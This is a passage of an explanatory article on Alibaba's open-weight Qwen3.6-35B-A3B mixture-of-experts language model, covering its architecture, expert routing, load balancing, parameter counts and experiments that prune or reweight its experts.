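# Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: a sparse mixture-of-experts language model with three billion active parameters

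## What Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a large language model from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which released it on 16 April 2026. It takes text, images and video as input and produces text. It has about 35 billion learned numbers, called parameters, but uses only about 3 billion of them to process each fragment of text. Alibaba has published all the parameters for anyone to download. The company aimed the release mainly at agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands.

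### Tokens, parameters and layers

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole common words and otherwise pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. To write, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With this basic procedure, a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes through the model, so the amount of computation in each pass matters a great deal.

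Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn the input into those probabilities. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm gradually adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. Parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published them. According to the Qwen Team's model card of April 2026, the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B download consists of weights and configuration files. Developers can use these to run the model or train it further, but not to repeat the original training, so the launch post on Alibaba Cloud's website overstates the model's openness when it calls it "fully open-source".

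Like nearly all current language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a variant of the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer converts each token into a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each modify it. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form for an earlier Qwen generation, in which every layer consists of attention and a feed-forward network.

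Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and adds a weighted blend of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. In "Maria put the letter in her bag and closed it", attention can add information from "bag" to the vector for "it".

The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result to the original length. In Qwen2-7B, which Yang and colleagues describe, the vector grows from 3,584 numbers to 18,944 and then shrinks back. By calculation from the published sizes, the model's feed-forward networks hold about 5.7 billion parameters, which is most of its total. They are therefore a good place to start when reducing the computation a large transformer needs.

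### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model can grow without a proportional increase in computation because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Engineers call such a model sparse because only a small part of it is active at a time. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and any division of labour among them develops during training.

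The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models performed about as well as its dense models trained on the same pretraining data, with a fifth of the active parameters. The Qwen3 range also included two models of similar total size: Qwen3-32B, which is dense and uses all 32 billion parameters on every token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion. The performance results are the developer's own and cover models before post-training, but they explain why Alibaba has kept building sparse models.

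Using only three billion parameters per token reduces computation but not storage. The next token may go to any of the experts, so the computer has to keep all 35 billion parameters available.

### The name and the release

The model's name follows a pattern Alibaba has used since at least 2024. Yang and colleagues explain it for Qwen2-57B-A14B, which has 57 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active for each token. By the same pattern, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B belongs to the Qwen3.6 generation and has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion, or about 8.6 percent, are active for each token.

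Both figures are rounded. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen's card for a later version gives 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters. Qwen's Qwen3.6 collection on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 36 billion parameters, probably because the model card's 35 billion covers only the language model, while the download also includes a vision encoder, which converts images and video frames into vectors the language model can process.

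The best evidence for the release date is the developer's own news log on GitHub (Qwen, 2026), which gives 16 April 2026. CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* also refers to a Thursday announcement, and 16 April was a Thursday. noze's *Qwen3.6*, a secondary account, gives 17 April.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the first open-weight model of the Qwen3.6 generation. Two weeks earlier, on 2 April, Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus, which customers could use only through Alibaba's servers. A dense open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed on 22 April. The open models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which allows people to use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. Alibaba Cloud also offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through its API under the name qwen3.6-flash. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks and tests models, lists eight companies that offer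 the model as a service on its page *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, and gives Alibaba's own price as $0.38 per million input tokens and $2.25 per million output tokens.

By default, the model runs in thinking mode, writing out its reasoning before its answer, but users can switch to non-thinking mode, in which it answers directly. On Alibaba's service, Artificial Analysis measured about 30 seconds before the first token of the answer with thinking on and about 3 seconds with it off. Alibaba first combined the two modes in a single model with Qwen3 in 2025. Before that, users had to switch from the ordinary Qwen2.5 models to QwQ, a separate reasoning model. Qwen3 users could also turn thinking on and off by typing a short command into the conversation. The Qwen team does not officially support those commands in Qwen3.6, so a developer has to change a setting in the request.

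### The earlier designs

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the fourth in a line of models that all use about 3 billion parameters per token. The models differ in their number of experts, whether they have a shared expert (one that processes every token, regardless of routing), and their kind of attention.

| Model | Date | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Active routed experts | Shared expert | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
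| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | full |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 11 September 2025 | 48 | 512 | 10 | 1 | hybrid |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24 February 2026 | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | hybrid |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 April 2026 | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | hybrid |

Qwen3-30B-A3B already had many small experts, and the reasoning behind them goes back to Qwen2 and earlier work outside Alibaba. Yang and colleagues argue that, for the same number of total and active expert parameters, many small experts offer a richer set of combinations than a few big ones. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which picks two experts out of eight, has 28 possible pairs in each layer, whereas picking eight out of 256 allows about 410 trillion combinations. Most of those combinations may never be useful, and the count alone doesn't measure quality.

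The biggest change came with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Alibaba's new model uses hybrid attention layers and a sparse MoE architecture*, the Qwen team started from the Qwen3-30B-A3B architecture, raised the number of experts from 128 to 512, and replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Ordinary attention stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while Gated DeltaNet condenses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The remaining quarter kept full attention, with an added gate, and can still access each earlier token. According to Qwen's model card, the pretrained version beat the dense Qwen3-32B at a tenth of the training cost and produced output ten times as fast on texts longer than 32,000 tokens.

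Qwen3-Next also brought back the shared expert. Qwen2's mixture-of-experts model had eight in each layer, and Qwen3 had none. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the practical problems of post-training, the single shared expert in the newer models supplies a baseline of common knowledge and steadies the router, which leaves the other experts freer to specialise.

The same guide describes a trend towards more and finer experts with fewer of them active. The trend holds between the two models the guide compares, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (the largest model of its generation), but it is less consistent among the models with 3 billion active parameters. In those, the share of routed experts active for each token fell from 6.25 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 2 percent in Qwen3-Next, then rose to about 3 percent in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Total parameters fell from 80 billion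 in Qwen3-Next to 35 billion in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which makes the newer model much easier to fit on a single machine.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B seems to have the same architecture as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* (2026), the documentation for the software that loads these models, has default settings modelled on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The vocabulary, the number and width of the layers, the attention heads and the expert counts all match the Qwen3.6 card. Only the maximum text length differs, and its default of 32,768 tokens is well below what either model is built for. Alibaba reports higher coding scores for the newer model, such as 73.4 against 70.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs. If the architecture is the same, the higher scores must come from differences in training or in how the team ran the tests.

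Qwen4-35B-A3B followed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The two models have the same nominal total and active parameter counts.

### The published specification

The main figures on the Qwen team's model card are these:

| Item | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 35 billion total, 3 billion active | The language model as a whole, and the part that processes one token |
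| Vocabulary | 248,320 (padded) | The table that converts tokens into vectors at the start, and the output stage that scores every possible next token at the end |
| Hidden size | 2,048 | The length of the vector that carries each token from layer to layer |
| Layers | 40 | The depth of the stack |
| Attention | 30 layers of Gated DeltaNet, 10 of gated attention | The first part of each layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens |
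| Experts | 256 per layer | The small feed-forward networks among which the router chooses, in the second part of each layer |
| Active experts | 8 routed and 1 shared | The experts that process a given token in a given layer |
| Expert width | 512 | The length of the vector inside one expert |
| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | The longest text, input and output together, that the model handles without special settings |

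The model's 40 layers form ten groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one gated attention layer. Every layer ends in its own set of experts, which share no parameters with those in other layers, so the model has 10,240 routed experts and 40 shared ones in total.

"Padded" means that the vocabulary table has more rows than there are tokens. Yang and colleagues mention the same practice in Qwen2 and attribute it to distributed training, where engineers split the table across many chips. Even allowing for padding, the vocabulary is far larger than Qwen3's 151,669 entries. Alibaba also extended its language coverage from 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3 to 201 in Qwen3.5. Some entries mark where an image or piece of video belongs in the input, instead of representing text, and the vision encoder's output goes there.

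Each expert is small. It reduces a vector of 2,048 numbers to 512 before restoring the original length, whereas the feed-forward network in Qwen2-7B expands its vector about fivefold. The nine experts that process a token have a combined inner width of 4,608, a little over twice the hidden size. All the experts in one layer, including the shared expert, have a combined inner width of 131,584.

Artificial Analysis says the context window is equivalent to about 393 A4 pages. The model's reasoning counts as output, so it uses part of that space. The Qwen team advises users to keep a window of at least 128,000 tokens even if they are short of memory. The team says the window can be extended to as many as 1,010,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's information about token positions.

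## How a token is routed through the experts

In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to the token's vector of 2,048 numbers. The software then rescales this vector, runs it through a few experts, and adds their combined output to the vector as it was before rescaling, so the experts adjust the vector instead of replacing it. Each layer has its own router, which selects eight experts for the token, so the token passes through 320 routed experts over the 40 layers.

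### The routing formula

The router is a single matrix, *W*, with one row of 2,048 learned numbers for each of the 256 experts. The code in vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling.qwen3_5_moe* defines it with no added constants. Multiplying *W* by the token's vector *x* produces 256 scores, one per expert. For vectors of a given length, an expert's score is highest when its row points in the same direction as the token's vector. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calls such a row the expert's "centroid".

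The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If *zᵢ* is the score of expert *i*, then

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … + exp(*z₂₅₆*))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. When one score exceeds another by 1, its probability is about 2.7 times as high.

The software keeps the eight largest probabilities, drops the other 248 experts and divides each of the eight by their sum. This step, called renormalisation, gives the weights:

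*wᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (sum of the eight largest probabilities)

Each selected expert *Eᵢ* processes *x*, and the layer adds up the results. With the selected experts numbered 1 to 8, the output is

*y* = *w₁E₁*(*x*) + *w₂E₂*(*x*) + … + *w₈E₈*(*x*) + *g* · *E*ₛₕₐᵣₑ𝒹(*x*)

where the last term comes from the shared expert and *g* is its gate. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, give this formula for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, describes the same order of steps after reading the architecture from the released files.

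Because of the division, the eight weights always add up to 1, however evenly the router spreads its probability. The sum over all 256 experts also cancels out, so a softmax over the eight highest scores alone would give the same weights. Some other designs skip the division. Dai and colleagues use the raw probabilities as the weights, so the experts' combined contribution shrinks when the router spreads its probability widely. In a model with 256 experts, Chen and Yao found that the top eight hold only about 18 percent of the probability on average, so the division makes their weights about 5.5 times larger.

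The shared expert does not compete for a place among the eight. According to the code that Hugging Face publishes for this class of model, its gate is

*g* = sigmoid(*v* · *x*)

where *v* is another learned list of 2,048 numbers and the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate can reduce the shared expert's contribution almost to nothing. Chen and Yao measured average gate values of 0.151 in the layers with Gated DeltaNet and 0.178 in those with full attention, with a rise to 0.405 in the last layer. For comparison, the average routed weight is 0.125, since eight weights share a total of 1. The shared expert thus typically counts for slightly more than one routed expert, at least by weight. Its actual influence also depends on how large its output vector is.

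### A small example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a layer has six routed experts and selects two, that vectors have only two numbers, and that the router gives a token these probabilities:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Experts 2 and 5 have the highest probabilities, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each probability by 0.50 gives the two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The model does not run the other four experts for this token.

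If expert 2 turns the token's vector into (2, −1) and expert 5 turns it into (1, 4), the weighted sum is 0.6 × (2, −1) + 0.4 × (1, 4) = (1.6, 1.0). If the shared expert produces (3, −2) and its gate is 0.2, it adds (0.6, −0.4), for a total of (2.2, 0.6). The layer adds this total to the vector the token had before this stage, so (5, 1) becomes (7.2, 1.6).

In practice, the software handles many tokens together. Hugging Face's code goes through the experts one at a time. For each expert, it gathers all the tokens routed there, processes them as a group and adds each weighted result to the corresponding token's output. It skips experts with no tokens.

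### Inside an expert

Each expert is a small feed-forward network with three matrices. Two of them, usually called "gate" and "up", each convert the 2,048 numbers of the token's vector into 512. The third, "down", converts 512 numbers back into 2,048. In full:

*E*(*x*) = *W*_down (SiLU(*W*_gate *x*) ⊙ (*W*_up *x*))

⊙ means multiplying the two lists of 512 numbers position by position. SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

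The formula can be read as dividing the expert into 512 small units. For each token, the gate matrix determines how far each unit is open, and the up matrix supplies a value to let through. The unit multiplies the two and uses the product to scale its own column of the down matrix, a fixed pattern of 2,048 numbers, which it adds to the expert's output. A unit whose gate is near zero therefore adds almost nothing. The shared expert has the same internal structure and width of 512, plus a separate gate that scales its whole output by one number.

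### Counting the parameters

The sizes of these matrices account for nearly all of the model. One expert has

3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3,145,728 parameters,

or about 3.15 million. With 256 experts in each of 40 layers, the routed experts come to 32.2 billion. Chen and Yao counted the parameters in the released files and got the same 32.212 billion, out of 35.952 billion in the whole download, or 89.6 percent. Checking the files themselves is worthwhile for this model, because Jha found secondary sources that disagreed about its number of experts by a factor of two.

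Chen and Yao put the rest of the text model at 2.448 billion parameters. The table breaks that figure into parts calculated from the published dimensions and gives the number of parameters used to process each token.

| Part | Stored (billions) | In use for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 32.212 | 1.007 |
| Input embedding table | 0.509 | one row of 2,048 numbers |
| Output layer | 0.509 | 0.509 |
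| Gated DeltaNet, 30 layers | 1.012 | 1.012 |
| Full attention, 10 layers | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Shared experts and their gates | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Routers | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| **Text model** | **34.66** | **2.95** |
| Multi-token-prediction head | 0.845 | |
| Vision tower | 0.447 | |
| **Whole download** | **35.95** | |

The input embedding table and the output layer each hold 248,320 × 2,048 numbers. Hugging Face's documentation lists separate tables as the default, and the parameter count from the files is consistent only with two tables. Some other models share one table to save space.

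The "A3B" in the name refers to the roughly 3 billion parameters active per token, though the exact count depends on whether the input table is included. The eight routed experts use 1.01 billion parameters per token across all layers, and adding the other 2.448 billion gives about 3.45 billion. But a token needs only one row of the input table, which the software looks up without any multiplication, so it makes sense to leave the table out, which gives about 2.95 billion. Both totals round to 3 billion. The output layer stays in the count because the model has to score every vocabulary entry to choose the next token.

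The model doesn't use its vision encoder when the input is only text. The multi-token-prediction head is an extra layer that predicts tokens further ahead, and software can use those predictions to generate text faster. Jha notes that this layer has its own experts. By calculation, a full set of 256 makes up 0.805 billion of its 0.845 billion parameters. The vision encoder and the prediction head together account for the difference between the published totals of 35 and 36 billion parameters.

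In the table, the routed and shared experts make up about 90 percent of the download but only about 38 percent of the parameters used for each token. The attention parts make up under 4 percent of the download but about 44 percent of the parameters used per token, and most of the rest of those are in the output layer. The routers are a negligible share of both columns, since each has only a sixth as many parameters as a single expert.

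### Why the experts are small and numerous

The idea of combining expert networks dates from the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published by Noam Shazeer and colleagues in 2017, introduced the modern form, in which a router activates only the few experts it scores highest for each token. For some years afterwards, designers tended to use a small number of large experts, often 8 or 16 per layer, and sent each token to one or two.

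Dai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, argued in 2024 that this arrangement wastes parameters in two ways. When there are few experts, each one receives many unrelated kinds of tokens and has to store very different knowledge in the same matrices. Processing nearly any token also requires some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so several experts learn it separately.

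For the first problem, they proposed splitting each expert into smaller ones and activating proportionally more of them, which keeps the total size and the computation per token the same. In their example, a layer with 16 experts that selects two has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts, of which the router selects eight, so there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations.

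The eight experts that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects have a combined width of 4,096. Alibaba could have built 32 experts of that width and selected one for each token, with the same storage and almost the same computation, but the router would have had only 32 options per layer instead of 410 trillion.

To address the second problem, Dai and colleagues used shared experts to hold the common knowledge. They added the shared experts' output at full strength, without a gate like the one in Qwen3.6.

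Their experiments support the combined design, though mostly at small scale. A model with 2 billion parameters matched a model built on an older design, GShard, with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. It also came close to a dense model with the same total number of parameters, whose performance Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit for a mixture of experts. A 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA2 7B while using about 40 percent of the computation.

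Alibaba Cloud reported for Qwen3-Next that adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed steadily reduced the training loss, the error that training tries to minimise. This suggests that the 512 experts in Qwen3-Next should be better than the 256 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which seem to have fewer in order to save memory. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 experts per layer, according to Chen and Yao. A later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also has 512 and uses ten routed experts and one shared expert per token, according to SemiAnalysis.

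### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Left alone, the router may not use much of a large pool of experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on also gets more training, which makes it more useful and raises its scores further. Dai and colleagues call the end result routing collapse, where the model always selects the same few experts and the others never learn much. Uneven routing can also slow training, because engineers usually spread the experts over many chips, and if one chip holds the popular experts, all the others have to wait for it.

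The usual remedy is an extra penalty in training, called a load-balancing loss. For a layer with 256 experts it is

*L* = 256 × (*f₁P₁* + *f₂P₂* + … + *f₂₅₆P₂₅₆*)

where *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens that select expert *i* and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router gives that expert. If the tokens and the probability are spread evenly over all the experts and each token selects eight, *L* is 8. If every token selects the same eight experts and they hold all the probability, it is 256. The selections are all-or-nothing, so training cannot adjust *f* smoothly, but it can adjust *P*, and the formula pushes *P* down hardest for the experts that are already the busiest. This is also the one place where the probabilities of the 248 unselected experts matter.

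Hugging Face's documentation gives this penalty a default coefficient of 0.001, which keeps it small relative to the main goal of predicting the next token. Hugging Face's software applies the penalty only if the user asks for the router's scores, so a developer who trains the model further with the default settings does so without any balancing.

The Qwen team found that the choice of tokens over which *f* is calculated has a considerable effect. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that large training runs divide each batch of text into micro-batches of a few sequences, and that common training software balances the experts within each micro-batch. A micro-batch often comes from a single field. If it contains only code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, so none can specialise in it.

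They solve this by combining the counts from all the chips before calculating the penalty, so the load only has to be even over the whole batch. The chips exchange only one number per expert. When there are too few chips to process a whole batch at once, the software keeps a running count instead. The table compares the two methods on models of three sizes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

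| Model (total / active parameters) | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.17 → 8.04 |
| 15 billion / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.78 → 5.60 |
| 43 billion / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

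The gains are moderate, and the 15-billion-parameter model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese-language test, stayed flat. In the smallest model, balancing over eight sequences instead of two helped more than raising the number of active experts from four to six. Training slowed only slightly. Each step took 5.8 percent longer in the largest model, mainly because the load on individual chips became less even, and adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent.

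Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came just from counting more tokens. They calculated *f* from a random sample the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full-batch balancing (8.038) and clearly better than with ordinary micro-batches (8.167). The improvement evidently came from the variety of the text.

The balancing method also affected how much the experts specialized. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15 percent of the tokens in the code, mathematics or English literature samples, while with full-batch balancing, many experts handled more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. Many of the same experts handled different kinds of Chinese text, and they hardly overlapped with the experts for code.

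Switching to full-batch balancing 10,000 steps into a 100,000-step run recovered only about half of the benefit, probably because routing patterns settle early. That may be why the Qwen team, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?*, normalised the routers' initial values in Qwen3-Next to prevent an early bias towards particular experts.

Alibaba has published much less about the training of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the Hugging Face model card, the Qwen team names pretraining and post-training as the stages but doesn't give the number of training tokens, the data sources, the computing power or the balancing method. The team also doesn't explain there whether it trained the model from scratch or continued from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Full-batch balancing is likely, since Alibaba Cloud mentions it for Qwen3-Next. Chen and Yao also found experts in the finished model whose loads are well balanced overall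 but differ strongly between code and encyclopedia text, the same pattern Qiu and colleagues obtained with full-batch balancing. This evidence is indirect, and other balancing methods can produce a similar pattern.

### What sparsity saves

The clearest saving is in arithmetic. Each active parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2.95 billion active parameters require about 5.9 billion operations, plus the operations that compare the token with earlier ones in the attention layers. If all 256 experts in every layer processed every token, the 5.9 billion would rise to about 68 billion, nearly 12 times as many.

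Using only a few experts per token does not reduce the storage the model needs. Each layer stores 256 routed experts but uses only eight for each token, a ratio Chen and Yao put at 32 to 1. A computer cannot reliably load the right eight in advance, because the router's scores in each layer depend on a vector the model has only just computed. Jha says that coding models of this kind, with 3 billion active parameters, run fast enough on a laptop-class machine, but that the full pool of experts determines whether they fit on it.

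Besides arithmetic and storage, running the model requires moving parameters from memory to the processor. Sparsity greatly reduces this movement when the model writes a single answer, because it reads only eight routed experts per layer for each new token. The saving shrinks when a server handles many conversations at once, because different tokens need different experts. If every expert were equally likely and each token's experts were chosen independently, 32 tokens would together need about 163 of a layer's 256 experts, and 128 tokens would need about 252. Real tokens share experts more than this, especially within one subject, but even a single long prompt can use most of the experts.

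## What happens when experts are changed or removed

Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so outside researchers can change its routing and measure the effect. Chen and Yao changed how much weight the model gives each expert and how many experts it uses for each token. Jha deleted experts from the model's files to make a smaller model for coding. Other groups ran similar experiments on this model or on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which seems to have the same architecture. Some of their results conflict with Jha's.

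### Perplexity

Many of these experiments report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. The software feeds the model a real passage and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *q₁* to *q_N* for a passage of *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *q₁* + ln *q₂* + … + ln *q_N*) / *N*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. Chen and Yao measured 6.64 for the unmodified model on Wikipedia articles and 2.59 on Python code, which is more predictable. Perplexity depends heavily on the text, so it is useful mainly for comparing versions of a model on the same passages.

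Perplexity is measured by giving the model the true earlier text instead of its own output, so a wrong prediction cannot affect later ones, unlike when the model writes an answer. A modified model can therefore have a good perplexity and still be unable to write a working program.

### How the router spreads its choices

Chen and Yao attached recording functions, known as forward hooks, to the routers in all 40 layers. They then ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code through the model. On average, each expert processed about 15,700 tokens of each type.

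The router spreads its probability across many experts. On Wikipedia text, the highest-scoring expert receives 4.6 percent on average, the top eight together receive 18 percent, and the top 32 receive 38 percent. If the probability were spread evenly, the top eight would receive 3.1 percent. Renormalization multiplies the top eight experts' weights by 5.5 on Wikipedia text and 5.9 on code.

The model depends on this multiplication. When Chen and Yao ran it with six experts and no renormalization, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 356 percent and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 81.65 to 54.20. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 128 experts per layer and a less even router, with the top eight experts holding about 30 percent. In its base version, the same change raised perplexity by only 0.7 percent.

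The typical layer had no idle experts on Wikipedia text or code, and no layer had more than one. The load was still uneven within each subject. The busiest half of the experts in each layer received 88.8 percent of the router's probability (their routing mass) on Wikipedia text and 81.3 percent on code.

The busy experts also differ between the two subjects. Chen and Yao listed the 64 busiest experts in each layer for Wikipedia text and for code. The two lists shared only 16.4 percent of their members, or about ten experts, while two random sets of 64 would share 25 percent. An expert that is busy with Wikipedia text is therefore less likely than average to be busy with code. The difference is larger in later layers and far exceeds what random variation between samples would produce.

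If a developer shrinks the model by keeping only the 128 experts per layer that are busiest on Wikipedia text, those experts account for just 38 percent of the routing mass for code. A random half of the experts would account for about 50 percent on average.

### Changing the weights and the choice of experts

Chen and Yao next tested whether the router's choice of experts matters more than the weights it gives them. All the versions in this table use eight experts per token, so they need the same computation.

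| Routing rule | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Change | Perplexity, code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.64 | | 2.59 | |
| Usual eight experts, equal weights | 9.95 | +49.7% | 3.11 | +20.3% |
| Eight experts sampled from the router's probabilities | 27.22 | +310% | 6.09 | +135% |
| Eight experts at random | 117.39 | +1,667% | 18.69 | +623% |

The second version keeps the experts the router selects but gives each a weight of 0.125. The third samples experts at random according to the router's probabilities. Chen and Yao conclude that selection matters about six times as much as weighting, and that the model effectively requires the exact top eight experts.

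The ranking is convincing, but the sixfold figure compares changes of very different sizes. Giving the experts equal weights is a fairly mild change, since even the top expert normally has a weight of only about 0.25. Sampling replaces nearly the whole set, because the usual eight hold 18 percent of the probability and, by calculation, a draw of eight includes only one or two of them.

Smaller changes to the selection do much less harm. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026), a study of running the model with some experts in slower memory, compared two standard ways of computing the same text. Both follow the normal routing rule, but they picked different sets of experts in 31 percent of cases, counting each token in each layer separately. The likely cause is rounding, which can swap experts with nearly equal scores. Under normal routing, the study's software matched the reference perplexity to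 within 0.12 percent. A method that favours experts already in fast memory lowered the MMLU score by 1.27 points. The model evidently tolerates swaps between experts with close scores, and the damage grows as the replacements rank lower.

### Running the model with fewer experts

Using four experts per token instead of eight would halve the computation in the routed experts. The usual way is to change one setting, after which the software picks the top four experts and renormalizes their weights to add up to 1. Chen and Yao point out that this removes four experts and also gives their share of the weight to the other four, whose outputs become stronger than they ever were in training.

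To separate the two effects, they use one number, *k₁*, for the experts that run and another, *k₂*, for the experts whose probabilities go into the division:

*wᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (sum of the *k₂* largest probabilities), for each of the top *k₁* experts

In the invented example from the previous section, the two selected experts had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, so their weights were 0.6 and 0.4. If the model ran only the first expert, the usual rule would raise its weight to 1. With *k₂* = 2, the weight stays at 0.6, and with *k₂* = 4 it falls to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The change adds almost no computation because the router already computes all the probabilities.

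Chen and Yao tested the settings on 2,000 MMLU questions and on 500 school math problems from GSM8K, for which the model had to write out a solution. The last column gives the share of solutions that reached the 512-token limit without an answer.

| Experts used (*k₁*) | Reference set (*k₂*) | MMLU | GSM8K | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (normal) | 81.65 | 95.0 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 6 (usual rule) | 79.05 | 92.8 | 6.0% |
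| 6 | 8 | 80.55 | 95.0 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 16 | 82.40 | | |
| 4 | 4 (usual rule) | 77.00 | 88.4 | 10.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 78.55 | | |
| 4 | 16 | 81.30 | 94.4 | 1.4% |

Halving the number of experts under the usual rule lowers the model's score by 4.65 points on MMLU and 6.6 on GSM8K. With a reference set of 16, the drops are 0.35 and 0.6 points, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The MMLU test could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, so a small loss remains possible. Chen and Yao also chose the value of 16 after comparing scores on the same MMLU questions, so the GSM8K result is a more independent check.

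With four experts and a reference set of eight, each remaining expert has exactly the weight it has in the normal model, but the score still drops by 3.1 points. Lowering the weights further, with a set of 16, recovers most of that loss, so restoring the trained weights is only part of the explanation. The best reference set size also varies between models. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which normally uses ten experts, running five lowered the score by 2.10 points under the usual rule and by 0.55 with a reference set of ten, while a set of 20 was worse.

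Choosing the setting by perplexity would have been a mistake. With six experts, perplexity was lowest with a reference set of eight, but that setting did significantly worse than the normal model on MMLU. C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, was also misleading, because no setting made a significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's results on it, not even the usual rule, which clearly harmed results on the other two tests.

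*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested cuts without the new formula on nine other models with small experts. Keeping about two thirds of the selected experts, with the usual renormalization, preserved 98.8 percent of performance on average. Deeper cuts did the most damage to long answers. With two of its eight selected experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 60 percent of its score on short knowledge questions but only 13.5 percent on mathematics and programming. Each generated step becomes input for the next, so errors can build up over a long answer.

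That makes the short answers in Chen and Yao's tests a serious limitation. They turned off thinking mode, the model's default, for GSM8K, and they did not test long contexts or long pieces of writing. Running half the experts also cuts the computation per token by only about 17 percent, because attention, the output layer and the shared experts still run in full. The model needs as much memory as before.

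### Deleting half the experts

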